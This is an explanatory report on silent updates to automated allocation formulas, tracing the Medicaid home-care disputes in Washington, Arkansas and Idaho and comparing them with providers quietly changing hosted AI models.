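# Silent changes in automated allocation formulas and the detection of harmful updates

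## Allocation formulas and what makes a change silent

An allocation formula is a rule, usually in the form of software, that uses facts about a person to set the amount of a benefit or a place in a queue. Governments use such formulas to allocate home care, disability budgets and donated organs. When they revise a formula, someone's care can be cut even though nothing about that person has changed. Companies that serve AI models over the internet also revise their products, often without changing the name. In both settings, the people affected may not be told, or may get a message that leaves out what they need to know.

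Several well-documented cases come from Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. The federal government and the states pay for it together, and each state runs its own version.

### Why the amount of care matters

Medicaid pays for help with eating, bathing, dressing, using the toilet and moving about, either in an institution or at home. *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2025* (Mohamed, Burns and O'Malley Watts, 2026) estimates that 5.1 million people used Medicaid home care in 2023, compared with 1.4 million who used long-term care in institutions. States must cover nursing facilities but can choose whether to cover most kinds of home care.

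Most home care reaches people through a waiver, which is federal permission to depart from some of Medicaid's usual rules, such as the rule that a state must offer a service statewide. The most common type, the 1915(c) waiver, serves people who need the level of care that an institution provides, and the state has to show that home care for them costs no more than institutional care would. States can also ration care. *States’ Management of Medicaid Home Care Spending Ahead of H.R. 1 Effects* (2025) reports that 37 states cap spending per person in at least one waiver, and that 19 limit personal care based on an assessment of what the person can do.

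A fairly small cut in paid care can determine where somebody lives. M.R., a plaintiff in *M.R. v. Dreyfus* (2011), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals case about cuts in Washington State, was 37 and had cerebral palsy, daily seizures and a feeding tube. Her mother, a registered nurse, cared for her at home. The state paid for 236 hours a month, and the mother worked further hours unpaid. A new regulation lowered the paid hours to 215, a drop of 8.9 percent. The mother told the court that she would have to find an outside job and move her daughter into an institution, so the loss of 21 paid hours would also have ended the unpaid care. A program manager for the state, who had never met M.R., passed on a case manager's opinion that the cut would not significantly raise the risk of institutionalization. But the state had conceded in its own planning documents that in some cases "a safe in-home plan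 of care will not be possible". Before any trial, the judges found a serious risk of institutionalization and told the lower court to block the cut while the case went on.

### From a questionnaire to hours or dollars

An assessor first visits the person and fills in an assessment tool, the questionnaire whose answers feed the allocation formula. *Calculated Need*, a study of home care algorithms by Osman, Paul and Weil, reports that more than 25 states use one such tool, the interRAI Home Care assessment, which has more than 250 questions. For dressing or bathing, the assessor enters a number from 0 (fully independent) to 6 (fully dependent), based on the most help the person needed in the previous three days. The software then calculates a result from some of the answers and ignores the rest.

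Idaho's software did this by adding and subtracting dollars. A federal trial court described it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012). For toileting, say, the assessor chose one of four levels, from "independent" to "total support", and the software attached a sum of money to the choice. The assessor did not need to know the sum. In symbols:

budget = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

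Here each x records an answer, each w is the dollar weight on that answer, and c is the constant everyone starts from. One participant's calculation for 2011–12 began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for age and added $8,881.87 for living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94, then continued through the remaining items.

Washington State sorts people into tiers instead, and publishes the full rule in the Washington Administrative Code (*WAC 388-106-0125*). Scores for cognition, medical complexity, behavior and daily living place each person in one of seventeen groups, each with a fixed number of base hours per month. In Group D, which includes people with severe cognitive impairment, a daily-living score of 17 gives 168 hours and a score of 18 gives 215, a difference of about an hour and a half of care a day. *WAC 388-106-0130* adjusts the base hours for help the person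 already gets from family and others.

Edits affect the two designs differently. A new weight in a sum changes the budget of everyone who gave the relevant answer. Shifting a tier boundary by one point leaves most people's hours unchanged but takes a large block of hours from the few who were just above it, so the change can look harmless in the program-wide average.

An eligibility test works in much the same way but ends with a cutoff. Osman and her co-authors took the real answers of one anonymous person in Missouri and ran them through the rules of five jurisdictions. The person qualified in Nebraska and Mississippi but not in New Jersey, Missouri or Washington, DC. The answers earned 87.5 points in Mississippi, where the threshold was 50, and 9 points in Missouri, where it was 18. Osman and colleagues conclude that these formulas enforce a state's view of who deserves care rather than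 measure need. One person's answers can't settle which state is right, but they show that there is no agreed correct output to check a formula against, so the practical way to see what an update did is to compare the new version with the old one.

### Four things that can change

An agency can change the assessment questions. In July 2018 Washington, DC, moved to the interRAI questionnaire, and of the 1,591 people whose eligibility it redetermined by the following April, 14 percent lost access to home care. The city introduced a new scoring algorithm at the same time, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the loss came from the new questions. It is hard to change the questions without changing the scoring, because the old weights were set for the old questions. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that Idaho also planned to introduce a new questionnaire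 together with a new budget model.

The weights or tiers can change while the questions stay the same. This happened to M.R. when Washington State kept its assessment but lowered the hours for each group, from 277 to 260 for one of the most disabled groups and from 47 to 39 for a group with lighter needs.

Software can also depart from the official rule without anyone having decided that it should. Machledt and Edwards (2023), in *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision Systems*, cite a home care screening tool that kept turning away people with cerebral palsy because its coding instructions did not match the eligibility criteria. The Markup (2020) reported a related fault in Arkansas, which came to light only through a lawsuit. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers who built wrong rules into benefits systems did so more often through error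 or inattention than deliberately.

The last element is human discretion, the power to depart from the formula's result. Washington State's Exception to Rule procedure lets people ask for more hours if their situation differs from the majority's. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* recounts how Arkansas replaced nurses' professional judgment with an algorithm in 2016. Removing discretion doesn't change any number in the formula, but people then bear the full effect of every error in it.

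These changes are visible in different places. Assessors will notice new questions, and new tiers appear in a regulation if the state publishes one. A coding fault may be visible only to the vendor, or perhaps to no one. The person whose hours fell sees only a smaller number, whichever change caused it.

### What counts as a silent update

The term "silent" comes from work on AI. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call an update silent when it materially alters how an AI system already in service behaves toward its users, "without corresponding public disclosure". To score companies, they use a stricter test that requires a disclosure to tie the change to a named version and an effective date. Under the looser definition, a new version number or a new evaluation is enough to keep an update from being silent, even if neither describes what changed.

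In both settings, a silent update is a change that materially alters how a deployed system affects its users, without disclosure of what changed and when. A change can be silent even if nobody intended harm or knew about it. The definition is vague about what counts as material. Abraham and Bucknall criticize AI governance rules for using words like "material" without a threshold, but their own definition relies on the same word. This is less of a problem for a benefits formula, because lost hours or dollars are easy to count.

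Some changes are more silent than others. In the most silent cases, no one outside the organization is told, as when a provider rewrites the hidden instructions that steer its chatbot or a vendor's code drops a diagnosis.

Sometimes a notice goes out but omits the change. A company may publish a list of releases that includes each new model and price but not changes in how existing models behave. Abraham and Bucknall found this pattern across the providers they scored. Such an omission may mislead more than no notice at all, because a reader who finds no change on the list will reasonably assume that nothing changed.

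A notice can also give the new result without the reason. When Idaho recalculated disability budgets in 2011, its letters listed some sources of information and then gave a sum after the words "your individual budget is calculated to be" (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 9th Cir. 2015). Someone who had kept the previous year's letter could see that the budget had dropped, but could not tell from the new one whether the assessor's answers or the formula had caused the drop.

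By contrast, the cut that Washington State announced in December 2010 was not silent by any of these definitions. About three weeks beforehand, the state sent recipients a letter that listed their old and new hours, the difference between them, and the reason for the change, which was the governor's budget order. The cut still put M.R. at risk of being institutionalized, and the state told recipients in the letter that they could not appeal.

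### Terms from software engineering

Programmers have dealt with harmful updates for decades. They call something that worked before an update and fails after it a regression. In a regression test, they run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for results that got worse. A test for a care formula could be quite simple, running both versions on last year's completed questionnaires and listing everyone who loses hours under the new one.

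The test needs a copy of the old version. In AI, a snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can call by its own identifier, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An alias is a stable name, such as "gpt-5", that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Google tells customers that its auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model". Customers who use an alias have agreed in advance to updates they may not notice.

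A changelog is a dated public record of what changed in each version, and benefits formulas can have one too. *WSR 12-13-068*, a 2012 rule amendment in the Washington State Register, identifies the earlier text that it amends and prints deleted words in double parentheses beside the current ones. The rule itself ends with a list of its amendments and their effective dates. However, the list omits the emergency regulation that first set the lower hours for January 2011, so a reader who relied on the list would date the cut to July 2012.

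### Hosted AI models and benefits formulas

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The user sends text and gets text back, much as a Medicaid recipient answers questions and gets a number, and neither can inspect the system that produces the result. The provider can retrain the model or compress it to save computing power. Without changing the model itself, it can also change the hidden instructions, the filters that block unsafe content, the sources the model searches, or the routing that decides which model handles a request. Any of these changes can alter the answers while the model's public name stays the same.

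A snapshot helps less than it seems to. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way for an outsider to confirm that the model, instructions and filters behind an identifier match the ones the provider evaluated. Similarly, the software that is supposed to implement a published Medicaid rule can differ greatly from it, as the cerebral palsy case shows.

The comparison has limits because a benefits formula is usually deterministic, meaning that the same answers always produce the same hours. If two versions give different results on the same questionnaire, that one case can prove that the update caused the difference. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so its output varies from run to run, and one bad answer after an update proves very little. A tester needs to compare many runs statistically. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters, to zero reduces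 the variation but doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot is still in use. Benefits decisions are also noisy, but the noise enters earlier, when the assessor evaluates the person. Someone whose pain comes and goes may look independent in one three-day window and need help in the next.

Medicaid recipients also have legal rights against the state, whereas chatbot users mostly have the provider's terms of service. Federal regulations require a notice of reduced services to include the reasons, and the recipient can ask for a hearing. These rights are less certain when a state changes the formula for everyone. The trial court in M.R.'s case held that a mass change gives recipients no right to notice and a hearing. The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision on disability discrimination grounds without ruling on that point.

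## Arkansas and the home care hours cut in 2016

Until the end of 2015, nurses at Arkansas's Department of Human Services assessed disabled people and used professional judgment to decide how many hours of paid help each person got at home per week. They had done so for about seventeen years, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The maximum depended on the program. *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit law firm that later took the state to court, gives it as 56 hours for adults under 65 with physical disabilities and, in practice, 48 for older people.

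In January 2016 the state merged the two programs into one, ARChoices, and began using an allocation formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to set each person's hours. A nurse still asked the questions, but software now sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. A nurse who thought the hours were too low could not move the person to another group.

Accounts differ on how nurses used ArPath, a 286-question assessment, before 2016. The Arkansas Department of Human Services states that ArPath replaced a paper form in 2013 "for determining eligibility only", and that its answers began to determine hours in 2016. Legal Aid says that from 2013 the nurse asked all the ArPath questions and then set the hours. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette also reported that nurses consulted ArPath when they made the decision. Both accounts could be true, since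 a nurse who had just used the questionnaire to establish eligibility would still remember the answers when setting the hours. In every account, a person set the hours until 2016. Some early news reports also called the formula ArPath, which obscures what changed. The questionnaire stayed and only its use changed, so someone could give the same answers in 2015 and 2016 and lose half their care.

### How RUGs sorts people

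InterRAI, the research coalition behind the home care questionnaire that many states use, designed the formula and licenses it to software companies. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an investigation for The Verge, describes how the formula works.

The nurse enters the answers, scoring everyday activities from 0 to 6, where 3 means "limited assistance" and 4 means "extensive assistance". The software then picks out about 60 items. Legal Aid's handout lists many of them: ventilators and feeding tubes, pressure sores, diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and quadriplegia, treatments such as dialysis, and symptoms such as fever and weight loss. Four everyday activities also matter a great deal: moving in bed, using the toilet, getting on and off it, and eating.

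Next, the software scores these items and uses the answers to follow a kind of flowchart to one of the 23 groups. It then looks up the weekly hours for that group, which range from 6 to 81 across the groups.

The researchers' formula sets only the proportions between groups, so that one level of need might get two or three times as much care as another. The state decides the actual number of hours. According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data on which it based those hours. The loss made it very hard to check later whether the hours in a group were enough for the people in it.

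By September 2016 nobody had qualified for the 81 hours at the top of the scale, and in November only 158 people were in the group that received 46. Most participants were limited to fewer than 40. Anyone who had been getting 48 or 56 hours was therefore likely to lose some of them even if the software made no errors.

As with Washington State's tiers, a small difference in an answer can mean a large difference in care. Lecher reports that for some people, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on any of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month. A nurse who watches someone get onto the toilet, for example, has to decide whether the help they need is "limited" or "extensive". If the flowchart branches between those two scores, that choice determines the person's group. The plaintiffs who later sued in state court received allotments that included 37, 32 and 22 hours a week, so a move from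 one of those groups to a lower one would take away 5 to 15 hours a week.

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and interRAI's president, didn't dispute that this could happen. He told Lecher that "there are always people at the margin who are going to be problematic". Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, also said that catching pneumonia could lower a person's hours by sending them down a different branch, which Fries denied. When De Liban said that assessors gave the same people wildly different scores though their condition hadn't changed, Fries answered that studies show this is rare. De Liban also described an amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems because the person had no foot, and nobody seems to have contested that example.

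### What people lost and gained

Seven participants who sued the state in January 2017 said the switch had cut their hours by 43 percent on average. The figures the Arkansas Supreme Court set out for each person also average 43 percent.

| Plaintiff | Main conditions | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peggy Sanders | Heart failure, kidney disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
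| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Winnie Winston | Spinal conditions, severe pain | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Marcus Strope | Incomplete tetraplegia | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Leg amputation, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones testified that with 19 hours of care a week, she stayed in soiled clothing and got skin irritation, went without food because she could not prepare meals, and became more afraid of falling. She had no family or friends nearby and couldn't afford more help. The other plaintiffs swore to similar experiences, including missed treatments and worsening medical conditions. The trial judge accepted this evidence, and the Supreme Court agreed that money could not make up for the harm. Both courts were ruling on a temporary order,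 before any full trial, but the department's appeal did not depend on whether these things had happened.

The seven people can't be taken to represent the whole program, because their lawyers chose to bring their cases. In the only statewide count, the department found that as of May 1, 2016, 47 percent of participants had lost hours, 43 percent had gained hours and the rest had no change. Legal Aid's lawyers quoted these figures in their court papers.

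Legal Aid put the 47 percent at about 4,000 people, which may be too many for May 2016. Nurses reassessed people about once a year, and Yarra kept his old hours until September, so the formula did not yet apply to everyone in May. The percentages may cover only people nurses had already reassessed.

The lack of data on how much people gained or lost is a bigger gap. State officials stressed that a substantial share of participants got more hours, and the 43 percent figure supports this. But Legal Aid complained in a handout that the department had never released the size of the increases or cuts, or said which kinds of people benefited. Many people may have gained an hour or two while a smaller number lost twenty.

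The people who came to Legal Aid, about 100 in a year, had mostly been getting 40 hours or more a week and had lost 20 to 60 percent of them. People whose hours went up had no reason to call a lawyer, so losses in this group would be larger than among participants overall. De Liban also told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the formula cut most recipients from about eight hours of care a day to about five. Eight hours a day is 56 a week, the maximum in one old program and more than the other allowed, so that comparison probably fits De Liban's clients better than the average participant. Still, the low ceiling under RUGs makes it believable that the most disabled people lost the most.

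### How the cause came to light

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week. An assessor's visit in 2016 went much as usual until the assessor finished typing and told Dobbs she would now get 32. Dobbs pleaded with her, but Dobbs recalls that neither of them understood what had happened. Nurses elsewhere in the state explained the cuts by saying, "It's not me; it's the computer," according to De Liban.

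De Liban first learned of the change from Bradley Ledgerwood, a city council member in the small town of Cash, whose mother had given up her job to care for him. Ledgerwood had already fought the department once over his hours, and this time he asked De Liban to look into it. Then other disabled people began calling "en masse", as De Liban told the Guardian in an interview that Legal Aid of Arkansas quotes. A careless assessor could have explained a single cut, but dozens of callers had lost hours within months of each other though their health had not improved, which suggested a common cause.

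In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. The lawyers knew there was a new computer system but had not heard that it involved an algorithm, and they got the calculations only after suing. Court records in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) show that the judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claim in July for lack of standing, ordered the state not to cut Jacobs's benefits until the case was over, and declined to stop the use of ArPath for anyone else.

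At the trial in October, De Liban asked Fries whether he could work out a person's group by hand from their assessment. Fries said he could, and he went through Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software was using the wrong calculation and that the state would restore Jacobs's hours. The test only required calculating the result from one person's answers in two ways, but nobody ran it until the federal lawsuit.

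According to Legal Aid's handout, Craig Cloud, who ran the department's aging division, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and did not know of anyone at the department who could explain it. They relied on the vendor, the Center for Information Management.

One of two faults found in the vendor's software concerned diabetes. InterRAI had more than one version of the formula, and the vendor had installed one that did not account for diabetes issues. Fries later wrote to the state that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of all beneficiaries, or around 1,700 of the 8,800 people in the program. But he would not call it an error. New York used the same version, and he considered the choice between the versions a "very, very marginal call", though he thought the more common one suited Arkansas slightly better. Douglas Zimmer, the vendor's president,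 said the company had believed it was doing things correctly. In late 2017 an official still thought the state was not counting diabetes.

The vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, so the software miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, mostly downward. Zimmer called it "an error on our part". The Markup combines the two faults and puts the number of people affected in the hundreds, but by Lecher's figures that is right only for the cerebral palsy fault.

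These mistakes caused only some of the cuts, probably fewer than half. Five of the seven plaintiffs in the state case did not have cerebral palsy, and the Supreme Court's account of their conditions doesn't mention diabetes. They lost hours because the formula worked as the state intended. Even if the vendor had coded everything correctly, the update would have harmed people and led to a lawsuit.

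Individual appeals did not reveal either fault. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedure. A participant at a hearing could argue that the nurse had written down the wrong answers, but had no way to know that the software was processing answers incorrectly. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut. After some discussion, one official wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

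The federal judge rejected Jacobs's claim that the state had no ascertainable standards for setting hours, but ruled for her on notice. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that the state could not reduce her benefits until it adequately explained why it planned to. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling, at 90. The department then began giving people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and kept using the formula. Dobbs, who had briefly got her hours back, lost them again.

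### The notice that left out the formula

Legal Aid's second lawsuit, which the seven plaintiffs filed in state court, challenged how the department had adopted the formula. An Arkansas agency must give at least 30 days' notice before adopting a rule. The notice must give the substance of the proposed rule or describe the subjects and issues involved, and interested people must have a chance to comment. If the agency does not substantially comply, the rule is invalid.

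In August 2015, the department included the RUGs rule in a 242-page packet. The notice of rulemaking at the front covered the merger of the two programs and an increase in the personal care pay rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter hour, but did not mention RUGs. On December 1, Cloud wrote to participants that their program was getting a new name and that "You will continue to receive the same services". Two weeks later, officials asked a legislative subcommittee to approve the rule, again without mentioning the formula.

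A determined reader could have found the rule in the packet, but a participant who read only the notice and the letter would have wrongly believed that only the name was about to change. The department argued that it had complied with the law and that the plaintiffs actually knew about the rule. Cloud admitted in court that the notice itself did not mention RUGs.

In February 2017 Wendell Griffen, a county circuit judge, temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs under RUGs. The Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order that November because the plaintiffs were likely to show that the notice was inadequate. The justices did not consider whether the formula was accurate or fair, and it continued to apply to everyone else in the program.

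On May 14, 2018, after the formula had been running for more than two years, Griffen issued a final ruling that extended the ban to the whole state. The department could not use RUGs to set hours "unless or until it is properly promulgated", meaning adopted by the correct legal procedure.

### The emergency rule

Arkansas law lets an agency adopt an emergency rule without the notice period if it finds an imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires a quick rule. Such a rule can last up to 120 days. On May 17, three days after Griffen's order, the department took an emergency rule with the same RUGs method to a committee of legislators, who approved it. The next day, the department told Griffen that it had complied with his order.

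Griffen called that claim "manifestly preposterous". At a four-hour hearing on May 23, he held the department in contempt of court and said it had manufactured the emergency (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). Chief Justice John Dan Kemp (2019) recounted in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* that Rose Naff, the official who had signed the justification for the rule, testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent peril. She also testified that the state would not lose federal funding for people already in the program.

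In April 2019 the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. Justice Shawn Womack reasoned for the majority that Griffen's order had barred RUGs only until the department properly promulgated a rule, and that the department had done so by following the emergency procedure, with a written statement of reasons and the legislators' approval. In Womack's view, disagreement with those reasons did not give Griffen a basis for contempt. Kemp, in dissent, thought the majority should have asked whether there had been any emergency to justify the rule.

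Although Womack's reading fits the wording of the order better, Kemp's fits its purpose. Griffen had banned the formula because the public never got a proper chance to comment on it, and an emergency rule brings it back without giving them that chance.

### The case for an objective tool

State officials justified the formula by saying that the old system invited favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and that an objective tool would give people with similar needs similar care. That is a fair concern when each nurse can choose any number of hours up to a ceiling. But participants pointed out that the state had no evidence that nurses had been biased, and the department produced no comparison of how consistent the two methods were.

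The department also argued that it had no choice. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which must approve state waivers, had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Griffen objected in May 2018 that nobody at the department had asked the federal agency whether nurses could allocate hours in the meantime. The department then asked, and in June George Failla, a deputy director at the agency, replied by email that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

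De Liban called the state's letter to Failla "very short and slanted" and noted that federal regulations don't require an algorithm. Before 2016, Arkansas nurses had used their discretion in programs that also ran under federal waivers. The email makes the department's position in May look more reasonable than it did to Griffen, but it doesn't show that discretion was unlawful, and the department could have asked the question before it declared an emergency.

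Fries told Lecher that he advises states introducing the tool to let people keep their old level of care or to adjust it gradually, and to give staff some room to change the result. Arkansas did none of this. "What they did was, in my mind, really stupid," he said. Fries was defending his own product, but following his advice would have softened the cuts whichever version of the formula the vendor had installed.

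The ban was also hurting people. The department maintained that it had no approved way to award hours, so it stopped processing new applicants and fell behind on reassessments. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for hours. Luke Mattingly, who ran a large home care agency in central Arkansas, agreed that the cuts had been wrong. But he said that "30 hours still goes a long way" for someone with none, and that the freeze was keeping elderly people from getting the help they needed to stay out of nursing homes.

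The department finally followed the ordinary procedure, publishing a permanent rule, taking comments and holding five public hearings in July. Disabled people told legislators how the formula had affected them, and the public health committees of both chambers recommended rejecting the rule. The rules subcommittee approved it anyway in September so that the waiting list could start to move, though its chairman, Kim Hammer, said that RUGs was "not the system we want". Griffen lifted his ban on October 8, 2018. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog by then of almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments. Because the new rule was in force, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal against the ban as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

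The notice law did not protect anyone's hours permanently, because the department could use the formula again after announcing it properly. The lawsuit did get officials and legislators to meet in person with the people affected, but three years late.

### The 2019 replacement

RUGs stayed in use for less than three more months. The day Griffen lifted the ban, the department posted rules for a different method on a state website. The new method would estimate the minutes of help a person needed with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing, and add them up. This is much easier to follow than a flowchart with 23 endings, because a person can look at the minutes for bathing and say they are too few.

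The rules also capped what the state would spend on each person in a year. People who needed total or extensive help with moving about, eating and using the toilet could get up to $30,000 worth of care. Those who needed it with only two of the three could get up to $20,000, and everyone else up to $5,000. This time the state phased in part of the change. Participants already above $30,000 would keep their level of care in 2019 and get 95 percent of it in 2020.

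The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette found from department emails that consultants for the nursing home association had been helping draft the rules since March, about seven months before the public saw them. Nursing homes compete with home care for the same residents, though the association denied wanting to take business from other providers. It had promised the governor to help save $250 million in Medicaid spending over five years. The department said its own staff had made all the policy decisions, including the spending caps. Dobbs heard about the new rules from her lawyer.

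The new method took effect in January 2019, with a new assessment tool, ARIA, that outside nurses administered. RUGs had mostly changed how many hours people got, but under the new system many people lost their place in the program altogether. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who fought both systems, reports that the state found 30 percent of participants ineligible. The figure comes from the advocates, who give no breakdown. By April 2019 about 30 people who had lost their place had contacted Legal Aid. The state had decided that some needed too little care to qualify and others needed too much.

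For many people the cut took effect at once. Medicaid recipients who appeal in time can normally keep their benefits until the hearing, but Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor appealed promptly and still went without care for several months. The advocates say they had warned the state about this problem more than 20 times. Elder sued in May 2019, and the other two joined in 2020. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the department restored the plaintiffs' benefits and conceded that stopping them had been a mistake, while the plaintiffs argued that such mistakes were its regular practice.

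The three sued individual officials as well as the state. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects government employees from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In December 2022 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case. The judges held that Medicaid recipients have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut and, according to Justia, saw no fundamental difference between this case and Jacobs's. Jacobs's narrow victory in 2016 thus helped expose officials to personal lawsuits over the next system.

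The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, of which each plaintiff received $120,000. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) lists the other terms. The department agreed to improve its notices and extend the time to appeal from 30 days to 35. People who appeal in time now keep their benefits unless they opt out, whereas before they had to ask to keep them. The department must also meet Legal Aid at least every three months and report how many timely appeals it receives. A sudden rise in that number could reveal another bad update sooner than phone calls did in 2016. None of these terms changes how the state calculates hours or requires it to compare old and new results before changing the calculation again.

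ARChoices served about 11,000 people at the time of the settlement. Similar disputes continue elsewhere. The National Health Law Program reports that in May 2026 it joined Legal Aid of Nebraska and other groups in suing Nebraska over a new assessment system. The groups allege that the system's algorithm has cut home care for many people.

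## Idaho and the disability budgets recalculated in 2011

Nobody could properly check how Arkansas had arrived at its weekly hours, because the department had lost the data. Idaho kept its records, and state employees had to explain under oath how they built their allocation formula and which checks they never made. They testified in a lawsuit that began in January 2012 and was still unresolved fourteen years later.

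The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerns a Medicaid waiver program for adults with developmental disabilities, such as autism, Down syndrome and severe epilepsy. The program had about 3,600 participants by 2016. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly budget for each participant, who then draws up a plan of services, such as help at home, nursing or supported employment. The plan can't cost more than the budget, so a smaller budget generally means less care.

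### How the software calculated a budget

An assessor went through a six-page form with the participant and a guardian or relative, then entered the answers into software that added dollars to the constant or subtracted them. Judge B. Lynn Winmill's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) uses one plaintiff, K.C., as an example. After the items for age and living situation, K.C.'s total was $30,167.94. Other items, such as feeding, toileting and the need for nursing, then raised or lowered the total to produce the budget. The software exported that figure into a letter, and nobody had to consider at this stage whether the money would pay for the care K.C. needed.

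The department used statistical software to calculate the weights that best predicted a person's Medicaid costs from their assessment answers, based on the records of earlier participants. A formula made this way can be accurate on average and still be far off for someone with unusual needs. It also treats past spending as a measure of need. If some group got too little care in the years the data came from, the formula would keep budgeting too little for them.

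### What changed in July 2011

The department adjusted the formula from time to time, and in July 2011 it changed several parts at once. It said it wanted to account for each person's living situation, though the Ninth Circuit noted that the court record didn't show exactly how the changes did so. The department gave the answers new weights, dropped some items, including whether a person needed help with mobility, and lowered the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75.

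That is a drop of $30,488.90, but people didn't necessarily all lose that amount. When analysts add an item to a fitted formula, some of the money in the constant moves to the new item. K.C. got $8,881.87 back for living situation. Without the old weights, we can't tell whether the other weights made up the remaining $21,607.03.

Dropping mobility may also have made statistical sense. People who need help moving about often need help with dressing and toileting, so the answers about those tasks may have predicted most of the same costs. But someone who could dress without help and still needed a person there to move around safely would have received too little money, and the average would not have shown the shortfall.

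Many participants' budgets fell that autumn. The letters giving the new amounts didn't mention the new weights, the missing mobility item or any change to the formula. They cited only an inventory of needs and a review of the case file, which directed attention to the assessor's visit. A family that wanted to contest the cut would have searched the inventory answers for a mistake, even though there may not have been one.

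Before the lawsuit, the department refused to disclose its reasons for the cuts, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization whose lawyers represented the participants, says on its page about the case that the department called the reasons "trade secrets" and would not release the formula. If the plaintiffs' account is right, the trade-secret claim was weak, because state staff had fitted the weights to the state's Medicaid records, and it's hard to see which competitor the state needed to keep the formula from.

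### The injunction and the 2015 appeal

Twelve participants sued on January 18, 2012. Winmill issued a temporary order for them within about two weeks, and in March the two sides agreed to an injunction. It required the department to restore the plaintiffs' services to their level before July 2011 and not to cut them again until it had sent a court-approved notice and offered a hearing. In 2014 Winmill extended the injunction to everyone in the program.

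The ACLU of Idaho estimates that the injunction restored about $30 million of assistance a year. That averages roughly $8,300 a year for each of 3,600 people, though not all of them had lost money.

The department appealed, and in June 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction. The judges found that the participants were likely to win under both the Medicaid rules and the Constitution.

The Medicaid rule about giving reasons applies to any "action", including a reduction in services. The department argued that calculating a budget did not reduce services, because people kept their current services for a while and had not yet submitted a plan for the next year. The judges answered that state reviewers could approve only what fitted within the budget, so a lower budget led to fewer services in practice.

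The constitutional claim rested on the Due Process Clause, which bars a state from taking someone's property without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that welfare benefits can be property, and that a state must give recipients notice and a hearing before it cuts them off. The person must have a legitimate claim to the benefit under some rule, not just a need for it. Idaho's regulations gave people that claim by requiring the department to set a budget from each person's measured needs and to base the plan of services on it.

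The department replied that each budget lasted only a year, so nobody could expect it to continue. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument too. The yearly review was a procedure for changing the benefit, and a state can't shrink a right by citing its own procedure for taking it away. The chance to appeal and perhaps get the money back didn't help the department either, because people needed to know the reason for the cut to appeal it.

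The court said a notice must give the reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". This standard is useful for silent updates generally because it depends on what the reader can do with the information. The 2011 letters didn't meet it. However, the ruling only kept a temporary injunction in place. The judges didn't examine whether the formula was any good, and the injunction didn't compensate people for care they had already lost.

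### Three drafts of a better letter

In March 2012 the department proposed a letter that explained in general terms how it calculated budgets, with a copy of the participant's own calculation attached. Winmill rejected it because participants still couldn't see why their budgets had changed since the year before. A second version failed in 2014 for the same reason.

In a third version, the assessor would explain a reduction by checking boxes. The first box said that the person's answers had changed since last year, the second that the assessor had "observed or verified" the change, and the third was marked "Other". This draft also failed, because Winmill saw that an assessor who had relied on somebody else's comments could check "verified" without explaining anything.

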